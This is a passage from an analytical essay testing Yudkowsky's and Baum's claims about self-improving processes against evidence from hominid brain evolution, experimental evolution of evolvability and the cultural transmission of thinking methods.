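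Selection can work on many independent mutations at once, but it has to take dependent ones more or less in sequence. The main series of hominid brain fossils covers 3.2 million years, or about 128,000 generations. If each mutation took 768 generations to spread, only about 166 could have spread one after another in that time. This figure is rough, because a mutation can start to spread before the one it depends on has finished, and mutations with larger advantages spread faster. But it gives an idea of how few successive adaptations, each depending on the one before, selection could have produced.

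Selection also lacks foresight, so each part of a new mechanism has to be useful when it appears, whereas an engineer can install a component that does nothing until the next one is added. This is probably why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things, although they work very well in the few places where they occur. None of these limits relaxed as hominids became more intelligent, so in this sense the process improving them stayed constant.

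### Whether the gains became harder to find

A constant improver may still run out of easy improvements. Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that this had not happened in hominid evolution. His simplest evidence was that it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million years to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If each step in intelligence had required several times as much selection as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

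These are three names on a continuous record, and nobody has shown that the two steps between them were equally large. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself. He replied that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes together looked like steady or slightly accelerating progress, but conceded that this reply was not rigorous. The argument rules out a very steep rise in difficulty, but it can't distinguish mildly diminishing returns from constant ones.

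Yudkowsky had used a more general version in his 2006 exchange with Baum, who thought that finding the software of intelligence was "NP-hard", meaning that the known solutions take exponentially more work as the problem grows. Yudkowsky answered that each further equal increment of intelligence should then have taken exponentially more generations, and that the history of the hominids "certainly wasn't logarithmic". He also passed on Justin Corwin's qualification that evolution may have been searching near the bottom of the space of possible designs, where big improvements were still plentiful. The hominid record would then cover only the easy improvements, and the hard ones could begin anywhere above that level.

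Another 2013 argument is that if returns diminished steeply, the leading species would slow down and others would catch up, yet humans have no near rival in intelligence. Poisons do show this pattern, since millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. The argument is weakened by the fact that humans had rivals until recently. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, find that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, and that Neanderthals ended up with brains nearly as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* of their time. The present gap therefore partly reflects which lineages died out, although chimpanzees did not catch up.

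### What larger brains imply

Yudkowsky's most careful argument starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which is then unavailable to muscles or the immune system. A species near equilibrium should therefore get about the same reproductive benefit from the last unit of energy each organ uses. If the last unit used by the brain gave less benefit than the last unit used by other organs, selection would shrink the brain.

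Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms so that the brain can do the same work on 19% of the body's energy. If extra thinking added little to fitness, selection would then favor a smaller brain that did the same work. Hominid brains grew instead, from which Yudkowsky concluded that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it.

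The argument supports a direction but not a quantity, as he acknowledged. It also depends on the premise that the brain grew because of what it could do, but brains can also grow because energy becomes easier to obtain. Among monkeys and apes, species with larger brains for their body size tend to eat more fruit, according to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, and stone tools probably improved the diet of early humans. With more energy available, selection could enlarge the brain without improving its algorithms. This would happen only if a larger brain was still an advantage, so the evidence against sharply diminishing returns still holds.

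Brain size also limits how much extra hardware the gains in intelligence could have required. Yudkowsky took human brains to be about four times the size of chimpanzees', which rules out any theory in which each step in intelligence needs ten times the computing power of the last. Most of the difference must lie in how the brain is organised, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were the main factor.

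### The fossil record of brain size

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers measure the space inside the skull. These are some of the averages that Tattersall and colleagues give, with the present-day chimpanzee for comparison.

| Species | Mean volume (ml) | Specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 405 | – |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, about 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
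| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* (Europe and Africa) | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, contemporary | 1,330 | over 500 |

From *Sahelanthropus* to *Australopithecus afarensis*, brain volume grew by about 6% per million years, assuming the single *Sahelanthropus* skull is typical of its species. The record is much fuller for the last 3.2 million years, for which Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 specimens. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their brain volumes implies growth of about 52% per million years. Brain growth therefore accelerated over the whole seven million years, which partly settles the doubt Yudkowsky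 expressed in 2006.

The acceleration was not smooth. When Gingerich grouped the specimens into intervals of 100,000 years, he found four phases that differed significantly from random drift. Brain size stayed roughly level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, then grew until 1.5 million years ago. It levelled off again for some 800,000 years, a period that would look like a stall if seen alone, and then grew from about 700,000 years ago until near the end of the last ice age.

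Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, asked whether brains grew within species or whether larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones. They assembled 285 measurements of skull volume and compared them with body mass and date. Because many of the dates, body weights and species labels are uncertain, they ran each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees. They found that brains grew relative to body size within species, and grew faster in later species. The correlation between how recent a species was and how fast its brain grew was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest.

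In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) had also found that models with acceleration fitted the hominids better than models without it. But *Evolutionary lags* (2026) describes a steep upturn with the first members of *Homo*, around 2.5 million years ago, and finds that a straight line fits very well without the two earliest points. Much of the same record can therefore be described as an increase in the growth rate followed by steady growth. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) summarise the evidence as a set of "partly correlated directional episodes" over about two million years, in a branching family rather than a single line. They stress that even this is unusual. In Gene Hunt's survey of 251 series of fossil traits, steady change in one direction was the best description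 of only 5%.

The fossil evidence does not measure intelligence. The makers of the earliest stone tools had brains no larger than their predecessors', and average brain volume has fallen by about 11% since the Pleistocene, while people invented writing and science. The fossils support Yudkowsky's claim that hominid evolution did not stall, but they do not show that each improvement in thinking made the next one easier.

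Gingerich's data help to answer whether natural selection itself changed. Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, used them to estimate how strong selection must have been to produce such large brains. Chance alone was very unlikely to have produced them, but ordinary selection acting weakly for a long time was enough. The long-term trend required a selection strength of only about 0.01, which means that a brain 10% larger than average went with about 0.1% more offspring, and they think even this estimate is too high. Biologists would struggle to detect so small an effect in a living population.

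Gingerich's rates support the same conclusion. From one generation to the next, brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations, about as much as other traits do in field studies of living species. The long-term trend was only 0.00011 standard deviations per generation, more than a thousand times slower, because most of the short-term changes cancelled out. Selection could have enlarged the brain much faster than it did. The brain presumably grew slowly because of the balance between benefits and drawbacks, or because further growth had to wait for better ways to organise it.

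### If selection shifted towards brains

The acceleration may have a duller explanation than positive feedback among the genes. The total amount of selection within a species has a limit, but selection can move from one trait to another. A contest between two scorpions may depend on armour, whereas one between two humans more often depends on brains. In the simple model, we can write φ for the share of selection that falls on the brain:

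dC/dt = φ · I · C^a

If φ rises, the brain improves faster, even if *a* is zero and selection as a whole is no stronger than before. Yudkowsky considered an extreme version in which selection on brains was a thousand times as strong since *Homo erectus* as in earlier evolution. The last 1.8 million years might then contain as much selection for intelligence as all the time since the first animals, so the short interval from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* would not show that the step was easy.

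He accepted that selection had almost certainly shifted in this way, and that the acceleration was therefore not evidence of increasing returns. But he denied that the shift could hide strongly diminishing returns. If each new mutation had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, evolution would have nearly stopped. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance of spreading, and takes about 23,000 generations, or more than half a million years, to spread. Since hominid brains did keep changing, the mutations responsible must have had much larger advantages. Extra selection would also do little to speed up changes that depend on earlier ones, which may be why a human brain still looks so much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

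The reply has a gap, because the formula sets a minimum on how much each mutation helped its carriers to reproduce, not on how much it improved their thinking. Yudkowsky noticed the difference in the case of sexual selection, where being only slightly cleverer than the other suitors may bring a large reproductive advantage. The same applies to any contest between hominids in which success depends on being cleverer than the others. As more of life came to depend on such contests, a given improvement in thinking would have led to more offspring, so mutations with smaller and smaller effects on thought could have gone on spreading at the same rate. The genetic argument therefore rules out a collapse in the reproductive benefit of each mutation, but not a considerable decline in how much each one added to intelligence.

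If cleverer hominids caused selection to concentrate on cleverness, then gains in the content base affected the improver, natural selection. They changed which traits it worked on but not how well it worked. Selection on brains remained as blind as selection on armour, and a gene of the same value took as many generations to spread. It seems right to keep calling the process weakly self-improving, but the division into improver and content base doesn't describe this kind of feedback very well.

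### If observers could only see a success

Another objection is that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if it almost never does, anyone who asks about it will live on such a planet, and may mistake extraordinary luck for evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

Yudkowsky's reply uses a result of Hanson's, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later examined. In one illustration, each person in a crowd has five hours to pick five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others take a hundred, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hundred-hour locks will have taken no longer on average than the ten-hour ones, because only very quick solutions fit into the time available. The times at which the locks open will be spread roughly evenly over the five hours.

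Very improbable steps in the evolution of intelligence should be spread widely over the history of life. If there were five of them in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took five million years or less would be about 0.6%. The path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is therefore a poor candidate for such a step. The chance is about 6% for the roughly 50 million years from a mouse-like ancestor to humans, so a very improbable step is unlikely there too, but harder to rule out. The origin of life or of complex cells could easily have been such a step.

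This answers the objection well for the hominids. The argument depends on how one reasons about one's own existence as an observer, which remains controversial, though Yudkowsky said that the conclusion holds on the assumptions that require any correction. It also excludes only steps so hard that they would normally take longer than the time available, so the hominids could still have been moderately lucky.

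### Whether selection ever improves itself

Baum's 2006 complaint was partly about natural selection. He wrote that evolution "evolves to evolve better", which is known as the evolution of evolvability and which Yudkowsky had allowed for in 2002. Wagner (2022) defines evolvability as the ability to produce variation that is both heritable and adaptive. Whether the evolution of evolvability makes natural selection a strongly self-improving process depends on where the added evolvability comes from.

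Some of it lies in the content. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which strong selection on a yellow fluorescent protein produced variants that folded more reliably and so tolerated more mutations. When the experimenters began to select for a new colour, these variants evolved it more quickly. Earlier gains made later ones easier while mutation and selection worked exactly as before, so the effect belongs to *a*.

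Other genes control how variation arises, and changes in these do alter the improver. Sex is the most important example. If two useful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, their descendants compete, and one mutation is usually lost unless it arises again in carriers of the other. Sexual reproduction recombines the genes of two parents, so it can bring both mutations together in one descendant. Sex therefore lets selection use many more independent mutations at once. It does not provide foresight, and changes that depend on earlier ones must still occur in sequence.

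The rate of mutation can evolve too, and the longest-running test of its effects is an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium containing a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The researchers also freeze samples at intervals, so they can revive the ancestor and compare it with its descendants in direct competition.

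In these contests, the descendants grew about a third faster than the ancestor after 2,000 generations and about 70% faster after 50,000. Fitness was still rising, but more and more slowly, roughly as the tenth root of time. In the simple model, that corresponds to a total exponent of about −9, which is severely diminishing returns. *Distinguishing among evolutionary and ecological processes shaping microbiome dynamics* reports a similar pattern in related experiments, with large early improvements followed by smaller ones, especially where conditions stay the same. Natural selection therefore does not guarantee the kind of progress seen in hominids. Lenski's bacteria faced a fixed problem and gradually used up the ways to solve it, whereas hominids lived among other hominids who were also improving.

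Six of the twelve populations evolved defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates to around a hundred times the ancestor's. This is a clear case of feedback to the improver, but these populations gained fitness only slightly faster than the others, since most of the extra mutations were useless or harmful. Such a defect also spreads easily only in asexual organisms, where it stays attached to any good mutation it causes. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates the two.

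Until recently, there was little experimental evidence that selection could favour evolvability for its own sake. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) provided some in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, by requiring lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between making cellulose and not making it. Each cycle began with a single cellulose-making type, from which the lineage had to produce a mutant that made none, and then a further mutant that made it again (ESPCI Paris, *When Evolution Learns to Evolve*). Lineages that failed at either change went extinct and were replaced by successful ones. Selection therefore acted both on individual cells within each lineage and on whole lineages according to how readily they could produce the next mutant.

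The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* reports that the researchers analysed more than 500 mutations and found that some lineages had evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as the original. This stretch was a short repeated sequence in a regulatory gene. Cells easily miscopy such repeats, and here the errors worked as a reversible switch. The switch took several mutations to form, and it could evolve further when the experimenters changed how often the environment alternated.

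The result shows that ordinary natural selection can improve the supply of mutations. The factor of 10,000 applies only to one place in the genome and one repeated task, so it doesn't measure how much evolution improved overall. A switch that helps a lineage return to an earlier state has no obvious use in producing something new. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found both kinds of benefit in self-replicating computer programs. Some programs evolved so that their likely mutations suited environments they had already encountered, while higher mutation rates helped programs adapt to entirely new ones.

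### How constant selection was

Over the hominid period, little of this could have made much difference. Hominids inherited sex and recombination from much older ancestors, and selection could not easily have favoured high mutation rates in a sexual species. The lineage-level selection in Barnett's experiment needs many lineages and many rounds of extinction, but palaeontologists recognise perhaps two dozen hominid species in seven million years. Lenski's bacteria would take only 53 years to go through the 128,000 generations in Gingerich's series, and for most of those generations each hominid population reproduced just as its ancestors had.

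The amount of selection and its target did change. Larger populations produce more mutations, and Yudkowsky mentions a claim by John Hawks and colleagues (2007) that genetic change in humans has become up to a hundred times faster since the start of farming. Much of that change involved diet and skin colour, and it came after nearly all the growth of the brain. "Roughly constant" is therefore a fair description of the improver in the evolution of the hominid brain, provided it refers to how selection works and not to how much selection acted on brains.

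Natural selection itself has changed over the four billion years of life on Earth. Early cells had no sexual reproduction of the kind that animals and plants have, and they probably copied their genes less accurately than modern cells, which would have limited the length of the genome that selection could maintain. Selection produced the machinery that removed these limits, which let it work on larger genomes and combine more mutations at once. By Yudkowsky's definition, that is strong self-improvement. But sex probably arose more than a billion years ago, and there seems to have been no comparably important change to how selection works in the human line since. Each round of this self-improvement takes far longer than the entire history of the hominids.

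## Human culture and the constant brain

In Yudkowsky's second example of a weakly self-improving process, the human brain is the improver and the content base is culture, which here means everything people learn from one another, from recipes to theorems. Everyone agrees that this content has grown enormously, but they disagree about whether its growth has made the improver more able. The answer depends on whether "the improver" means the brain a person is born with or the educated mind.

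### The case for calling culture weak

Writing is 5,000 to 6,000 years old, or at most 240 generations. Even a mutation with a 3% advantage needs more than three times as many generations to spread. Selection could hardly have built a complex new mechanism for thinking in that time, yet the period includes nearly all of mathematics and all of modern science. The average human brain is also slightly smaller than it was in the Pleistocene. Population growth explains some of the progress, but it adds improvers without making each one more able.

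In his 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky described how little control people have over their own brains. The brain has limited computing power and loses neurons with age. People can think about their thoughts, but they cannot observe or adjust how they form a concept or store a memory. When a problem is too hard for one person, more people work on it, "because we cannot solve difficult problems using one big human". Yudkowsky thought this a poor substitute for a better brain, since one human's advantage over six chimpanzees is much greater than six humans' advantage over one human.

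Yudkowsky also compared the brain's hardware with the computer industry's. The capacity of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning, grew about sixfold relative to other primates in the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. The comparison shows how slowly the brain's hardware changes, but it is little guide to how quickly machines become intelligent, because, as Yudkowsky granted, intelligence is more a matter of software than of hardware.

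### Baum's objection

In *What Is Thought?*, Eric Baum, a theoretical physicist turned computer scientist, stresses how much information evolution has compressed into the structure of the brain, which AI would somehow have to replicate (Hsu 2009, *Eric Baum*). But in his message of July 2006, which Yudkowsky quoted in full when he replied, Baum argued that language is enough to explain why human and ape intelligence diverged. Language lets people pass on "thought-programs", or procedures for thinking, so that millions of brains can each improve them a little.

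Baum held that these improvements "fundamentally affect thought itself". One of his examples was theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. He suspected that people had built much of it by thinking about one another and passing on their partial progress, for instance in bedtime stories. He also cited the axiomatic method, which derives results from a few stated assumptions, and recursion, in which a procedure uses itself. Somebody had to discover these ways of thinking, and people who learn them can solve problems they could not solve before. If Baum is right, gains in the content base do affect the improver.

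Baum also argued that the top level of an intelligent system may contain very little knowledge. In what he called a Hayek system, parts of a program bid against one another, and a fixed piece of code, the auctioneer, picks the highest bid. The auctioneer has no information about what it is choosing between. All the improvement happens below it, and Baum thought such a system could become as intelligent as one that also rewrote its top level. A process can therefore contain something that never changes and still get better at improving itself.

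Yudkowsky answered that it made no difference to his theory which level improved, because an agent can turn its *entire* intelligence to improving itself. This defends Good's intelligence explosion well, but it weakens the claim that culture is a weakly self-improving process. If the improver is the entire intelligence, it includes the methods a person has learned, so anyone who teaches a better method has improved an improver. To keep classing culture as weak, Yudkowsky has to count only the biological brain as the improver, as he did in his reply to Goertzel.

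The growth of culture cannot settle which definition is right. If its total exponent is 1, counting learned methods as content gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, while counting them as part of the improver might give *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5.

The choice of definition matters more when we use culture as a precedent. On Yudkowsky's definition, human history contains no example of an improver that improves itself, so we can learn little from it about a seed AI. Human history does contain a very long example on Baum's definition, though the changes go no further than learned methods.

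### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky began by asking whether chimpanzees would achieve human levels of technology if they had language. He granted that this was a real question, since a child who grows up in isolation may not be much more capable than a chimpanzee, which seems to favour Baum. But a person who grows up in total darkness will be blind, even though sunlight does not contain the software of vision. Genes build a visual system that needs light to develop properly, and they may have built a brain that needs conversation in the same way.

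Yudkowsky's example of what happens without a human brain was Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols. Kanzi had picked up "some interesting parts of the human operating system", but he could not go on to college. Yudkowsky compared cultural instructions to directions for pulling levers on a vast machine that no human built. Early AI researchers wrote down what they knew about how to be a scientist and turned it into code, but this did not produce a scientist because the machine that the levers control was missing. Carving the advice to try to falsify one's theories on a rock does nothing, though a person who hears it may learn something important about how to think.

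This argument is convincing about apes and rocks, and it counts against Baum's suggestion that language alone accounts for the difference between species. But Baum's main objection concerns two people with similar brains, only one of whom has learned to test theories by trying to refute them. That person will probably discover more. If we think of ability as the quality of the brain multiplied by the quality of its methods, better methods raise a human's score even though a rock scores zero with any method.

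Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He called the lever-pulling instructions important, and he found it plausible that much of human mental software is cultural, because selection can add only about one bit of information to the genome per generation. He still believed that most of the power lay in "firmware", the programming that people are born with. Otherwise, he reasoned, a human culture with a sufficiently different "operating system" could seem more alien to us than bonobos do. He had trouble imagining such a culture, though he allowed that he might simply lack imagination. The comparison is also limited because every known human culture has language, the cultural product that Baum considered most important.

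The next reply, the "cheap shot" about neurons, is harder to answer. People cannot speed up their neurons, and they cannot make them do arithmetic without noise by thinking. They also cannot move their minds onto a brain a hundred times larger, although hard drives were growing by that factor roughly every ten years. Learning does not change this underlying layer of the brain, and Baum's examples all lie above it.

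People have partly got round this limit by building tools. Baggs, Raja and Anderson (2019) argue that we should think of human cognitive abilities as spanning people and the environment they share. A person with a pocket calculator, for example, can do arithmetic without noise. On their view, culture has already improved some of the improver's hardware, outside the skull. But the person still reads the answer and decides what to do with it at the speed of a brain, so the gain is large for arithmetic and much smaller for thinking in general.

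Yudkowsky's last claim is that deeper changes have more power. He reasons that evolution designed both the neurons and the firmware, so if the neurons fall far short of what is physically possible, the firmware probably does too. That may be true, but he had figures only for the neurons.

Depth is also a poor guide to the size of a gain. Suppose someone has to put 1,000 cards in order. Comparing every card with every other takes 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines small ordered piles into larger ones, takes at most about 9,000. A person who knew only the slow method would need a brain more than fifty times as fast to keep up with someone who knew merge sort. For this task, a piece of culture helps more than any plausible improvement to neurons. Someone with access to both layers would do better still, which is the part of Yudkowsky's claim that still holds.

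The replies show that culture improves human thinking only down to a certain depth, but not that it leaves the improver constant. A seed AI would also have limits, since rewriting its software would not by itself change the chips it ran on. The difference between human culture and seed AI is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much of its own ability each improver can change. For humans, this depends on how much of the way we think comes from culture, which has yet to be determined.

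### Cognitive gadgets

Baum's examples were guesses in an email, but researchers have since defended similar views at length. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, reject what they call the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that people are clever because of the innate algorithms or raw processing power of individual brains. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in one respect, arguing that culture has built several of the basic mechanisms of human thought.

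Psychologists usually accept that culture provides the mind's "grist", its beliefs and techniques. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019) argues that culture also provides some of the "mills", the mechanisms that process this grist. A "cognitive gadget" is a specialised mental mechanism that children build through general-purpose learning, using information from the people around them. Genes contribute a "starter kit" that differs only modestly from a chimpanzee's. It makes humans more tolerant of one another, draws babies' attention to faces and voices, and strengthens general learning and self-control. Heyes thinks imitation, theory of mind and language are gadgets built on this foundation. Literacy is certainly a gadget, because writing is too recent for genes to have adapted to it.

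Heyes's account of imitation shows how a gadget could form. When a boy copies a man who puts his hands behind his back, the boy cannot see his own movement, so it is not obvious how he knows that the two movements match. One theory is that humans inherit a device for matching them. Heyes thinks children learn the connection one action at a time, whenever they see a movement while making it. This happens when they watch their own hands or look in a mirror, when adults imitate them, and when they move in time with other people.

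Several findings support her. A large study of newborns tested eleven gestures and found no imitation of any of them. Adults do not usually imitate robots, but after briefly making the same movements as a robot, they imitated it as readily as they imitated people. Imitation also transfers poorly between parts of the body. People who had watched a sequence of key presses could reproduce it with the same fingers in the same positions, but not with their thumbs. One would expect this if they had learned a separate link for each movement.

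Evidence on theory of mind is directly relevant to Baum's example. Nicaraguan Sign Language, a young language, at first had very few signs for mental states. Deaf people who learned it then were less likely to pass a test of whether they understood that someone can hold a false belief than people who learned it later, after it had gained more of these signs. The earlier learners were ten years older, which should have been an advantage if people developed theory of mind by introspection or by privately testing hypotheses about others. The likely explanation is that people need conversation about the mind to develop it.

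This would be an important kind of feedback, because Heyes considers theory of mind a key ingredient of teaching. *The cultural evolution of teaching* treats the ability to teach as a gadget too, which children assemble by watching and interacting with more experienced teachers. A culture that develops better teaching can pass on everything else more accurately, much as sexual reproduction improved the way natural selection uses mutations.

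Heyes's account faces serious objections. Eye-tracking studies suggest that apes, and infants too young to talk, anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. If they use the same mechanism as adults, that mechanism can't come from conversation. Heyes replies that they probably use a different one, and points out that distracting tasks disrupt deliberate reasoning about beliefs without disrupting the automatic kind. Some critics accuse her of citing evidence selectively, particularly on how far imitation and theory of mind are heritable.

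Other commentators on Heyes's paper accept a large role for culture but question the idea of separate gadgets. Ian Apperly points out that theory of mind, unlike reading, has no code to learn, since we can reason about the thoughts of people who are absent or dead. He thinks culture mainly provides a long apprenticeship in thinking about people. Paul Badcock, Axel Constant and Maxwell Ramstead doubt that one can separate genes from culture so neatly. The starter kit may itself have evolved because people increasingly depended on what they learned from others.

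In *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, Brown challenges the assumption that gadgets could evolve quickly and still be useful. This matters for any comparison with software, because Heyes contrasts cultural change with slow genetic change. Gadgets also have a weakness that hardware lacks. Heyes warns that a war or an epidemic could destroy people's means of acquiring knowledge as well as the knowledge itself.

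Heyes does not regard her case as conclusive. Literacy alone shows that culture can produce a new mental mechanism, so the question about self-improvement doesn't depend on her whole case. It is harder to show that people who have such a mechanism become better at inventing the next one. This seems very likely for language and writing, but the experiments on imitation and false belief did not test it.

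### What literacy does to the brain

Reading is the gadget with the clearest physical traces. All literate adults have a region in the visual part of the brain, the visual word form area, that specialises in strings of letters. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) tracked how this region changed in ten six-year-olds by scanning them six or seven times before and during the first year of school. They were testing whether letters take over tissue that would otherwise respond to something else, such as faces. Researchers call this "cultural recycling" because the areas involved evolved for other functions, as *Dyslexia as a Neurodevelopmental Disorder* explains.

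Adults' brains change as well. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, studied illiterate adults in India. According to the summary in *Learning to read Chinese promotes two cortico-subcortical pathways*, six months of lessons altered communication between the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and structures deep beneath it. The amount of practice seems to matter. *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults* describes 20 adults with poor literacy who took an intensive course and 10 who took a conventional one. An early electrical response to written words grew stronger in the intensive group as their reading improved, but did not change in the conventional group.

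None of these studies found that people had gained neurons. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* reports a direct count of neurons in deceased men, in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The researchers chose this part because earlier work had suggested that it could produce new neurons after birth. Men with at least eight years of schooling had no more neurons there than men with four years or fewer. Brain scans have shown more grey matter in people who learned to read as adults than in people who never learned, but a thicker cortex may have more branches and connections between neurons without having more neurons.

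The samples are small, and the neuron count covered one region in one sex, but the results fit what both sides of the 2006 exchange would expect. Culture changes how the brain is wired, so Yudkowsky's claim of "essentially constant brainware" is wrong if brainware includes wiring, though as far as anyone knows it is right about the number of neurons and how fast they work.

### An experiment with sorting methods

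Brain scans cannot show whether better ways of thinking accumulate over generations. To test this, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues organised 3,450 people online into 20 small societies (*Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, 2022). Participants had to work out the hidden order of six images. They could compare any two, and the images swapped places if they were the wrong way round. Participants earned more if they used fewer comparisons.

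Each society had twelve generations of fifteen people. The first generation worked alone. Each later participant could learn from up to three members of the previous generation, who left a demonstration and a written description of their method. Participants could see how well the potential teachers had scored in ten of the societies, but not in the other ten. Each society of one kind shared its first generation with a society of the other kind, so both kinds started with the same discoveries. The highest possible score was 1.

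| How participants learned | Average score | Average in generations 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 | – |
| From others, without seeing their scores | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| From others, whose scores they could see | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Two methods accounted for 80% of the cases in which the researchers could identify a method. *Selection sort* compares all fifteen pairs in a fixed sequence, which always works and scores 0.55. *Gnome sort* is more efficient but harder to explain, because each step depends on the result of the last. The participant compares neighbouring images, moves a misplaced one back until it needs no more swaps, and then returns to where they began moving it. With luck it takes only five comparisons. Only 20 of the 150 people who worked alone used it.

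When participants could not see scores, selection sort, the easier method, dominated nine of the ten societies by the last four generations. When they could see scores, gnome sort dominated eight of the ten, and more than half of the participants in the final two generations used it. Gnome sort remained difficult to learn, and 65% of the people who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves. It survived because so many participants chose to learn from the best performers.

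In a follow-up, people working alone had 52 attempts, as much practice as four generations. They did better than the societies in which nobody could see scores, but worse than those in which everybody could. Passing on knowledge therefore helped less than extra practice unless people could tell whom to learn from. The participants' brains were the same throughout, but a rule about whom to copy changed how fast the cultural content improved.

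In the experiment, people inherited a way of thinking and performed better because of it, which supports Baum. The experiment provides less support for a self-improving loop, because participants used gnome sort to arrange images and the researchers did not test whether knowing it helped anyone invent a better method. Progress also slowed. In the societies with visible scores, the average rose from 0.33 in the first generation to about 0.48 over the next seven, and then to 0.51 over the last four. A slowdown is expected in a small puzzle with few good solutions, but it need not occur in science, where one discovery often opens up new problems.

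### When culture changes the brain itself

Over a long enough period, culture may also have changed the brain itself. According to the "cultural brain hypothesis", brains grew because they let animals acquire and store useful knowledge. In humans, the accumulation of that knowledge then favoured still larger brains. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled this process to find out when it would take off.

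In the model, a larger brain can hold more knowledge but raises the risk of death, because it uses more energy and makes birth harder. An empty brain of size *b* carries a risk of b²/10,000, which is 1% at size 10, 25% at size 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge lowers this risk, helps its owners have more offspring and allows their group to grow. Individuals can acquire it by trial and error or by learning from others, and genes influence which they do.

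An individual who only copies others gains nothing from a brain that can hold more than its teachers know, so some individuals must first make discoveries themselves. Once a group has enough knowledge and its members copy accurately enough, selection favours better social learners. Larger groups have more knowledge to copy, which makes it worthwhile to learn for longer and to choose teachers well. Knowledge then builds up beyond what one individual could discover, and the benefits of larger brains outweigh their disadvantages because there is enough knowledge to fill them.

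Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated this with 50 groups of ten individuals, who started with small brains, no knowledge and no tendency to copy others. They ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five to six million years of human evolution, and repeated it five times for each combination of conditions. They counted culture as cumulative if an average individual had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's typical knowledge on their own.

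Few combinations produced a take-off. Copying had to be almost perfectly accurate when everyone started as a solitary learner, but an accuracy of about 85% was enough under many conditions when everyone started as a social learner. Environments that rewarded knowledge well also made a take-off more likely, as did ancestors who were good at discovering things for themselves. Strong competition to reproduce made a take-off less likely, because it favoured large-brained individuals who learned alone.

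The simulated species resemble real ones in some respects. Among those that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. However, the researchers chose the range of conditions and assumed that larger brains hold more knowledge. The model shows only that the feedback could have enlarged human brains. The simulations in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also produced a runaway process. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* explains that tests on real animals have mostly compared species, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

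If the hypothesis is correct, two processes that Yudkowsky classed as weakly self-improving combine into a strongly self-improving one. Natural selection improves the brain, the brain adds to culture, and culture changes which brains selection favours. Selection is still blind, but culture has made the brain better at improving culture, even increasing its number of neurons.

The loop is extremely slow. At the average rate in the fossil record, brain size takes some 230,000 years to increase by a tenth, while a better sorting method can spread in an afternoon. Yudkowsky requires only that an improver be constant "during the timespan considered". The brain therefore easily qualifies over the history of science, but not over the history of the genus *Homo*.

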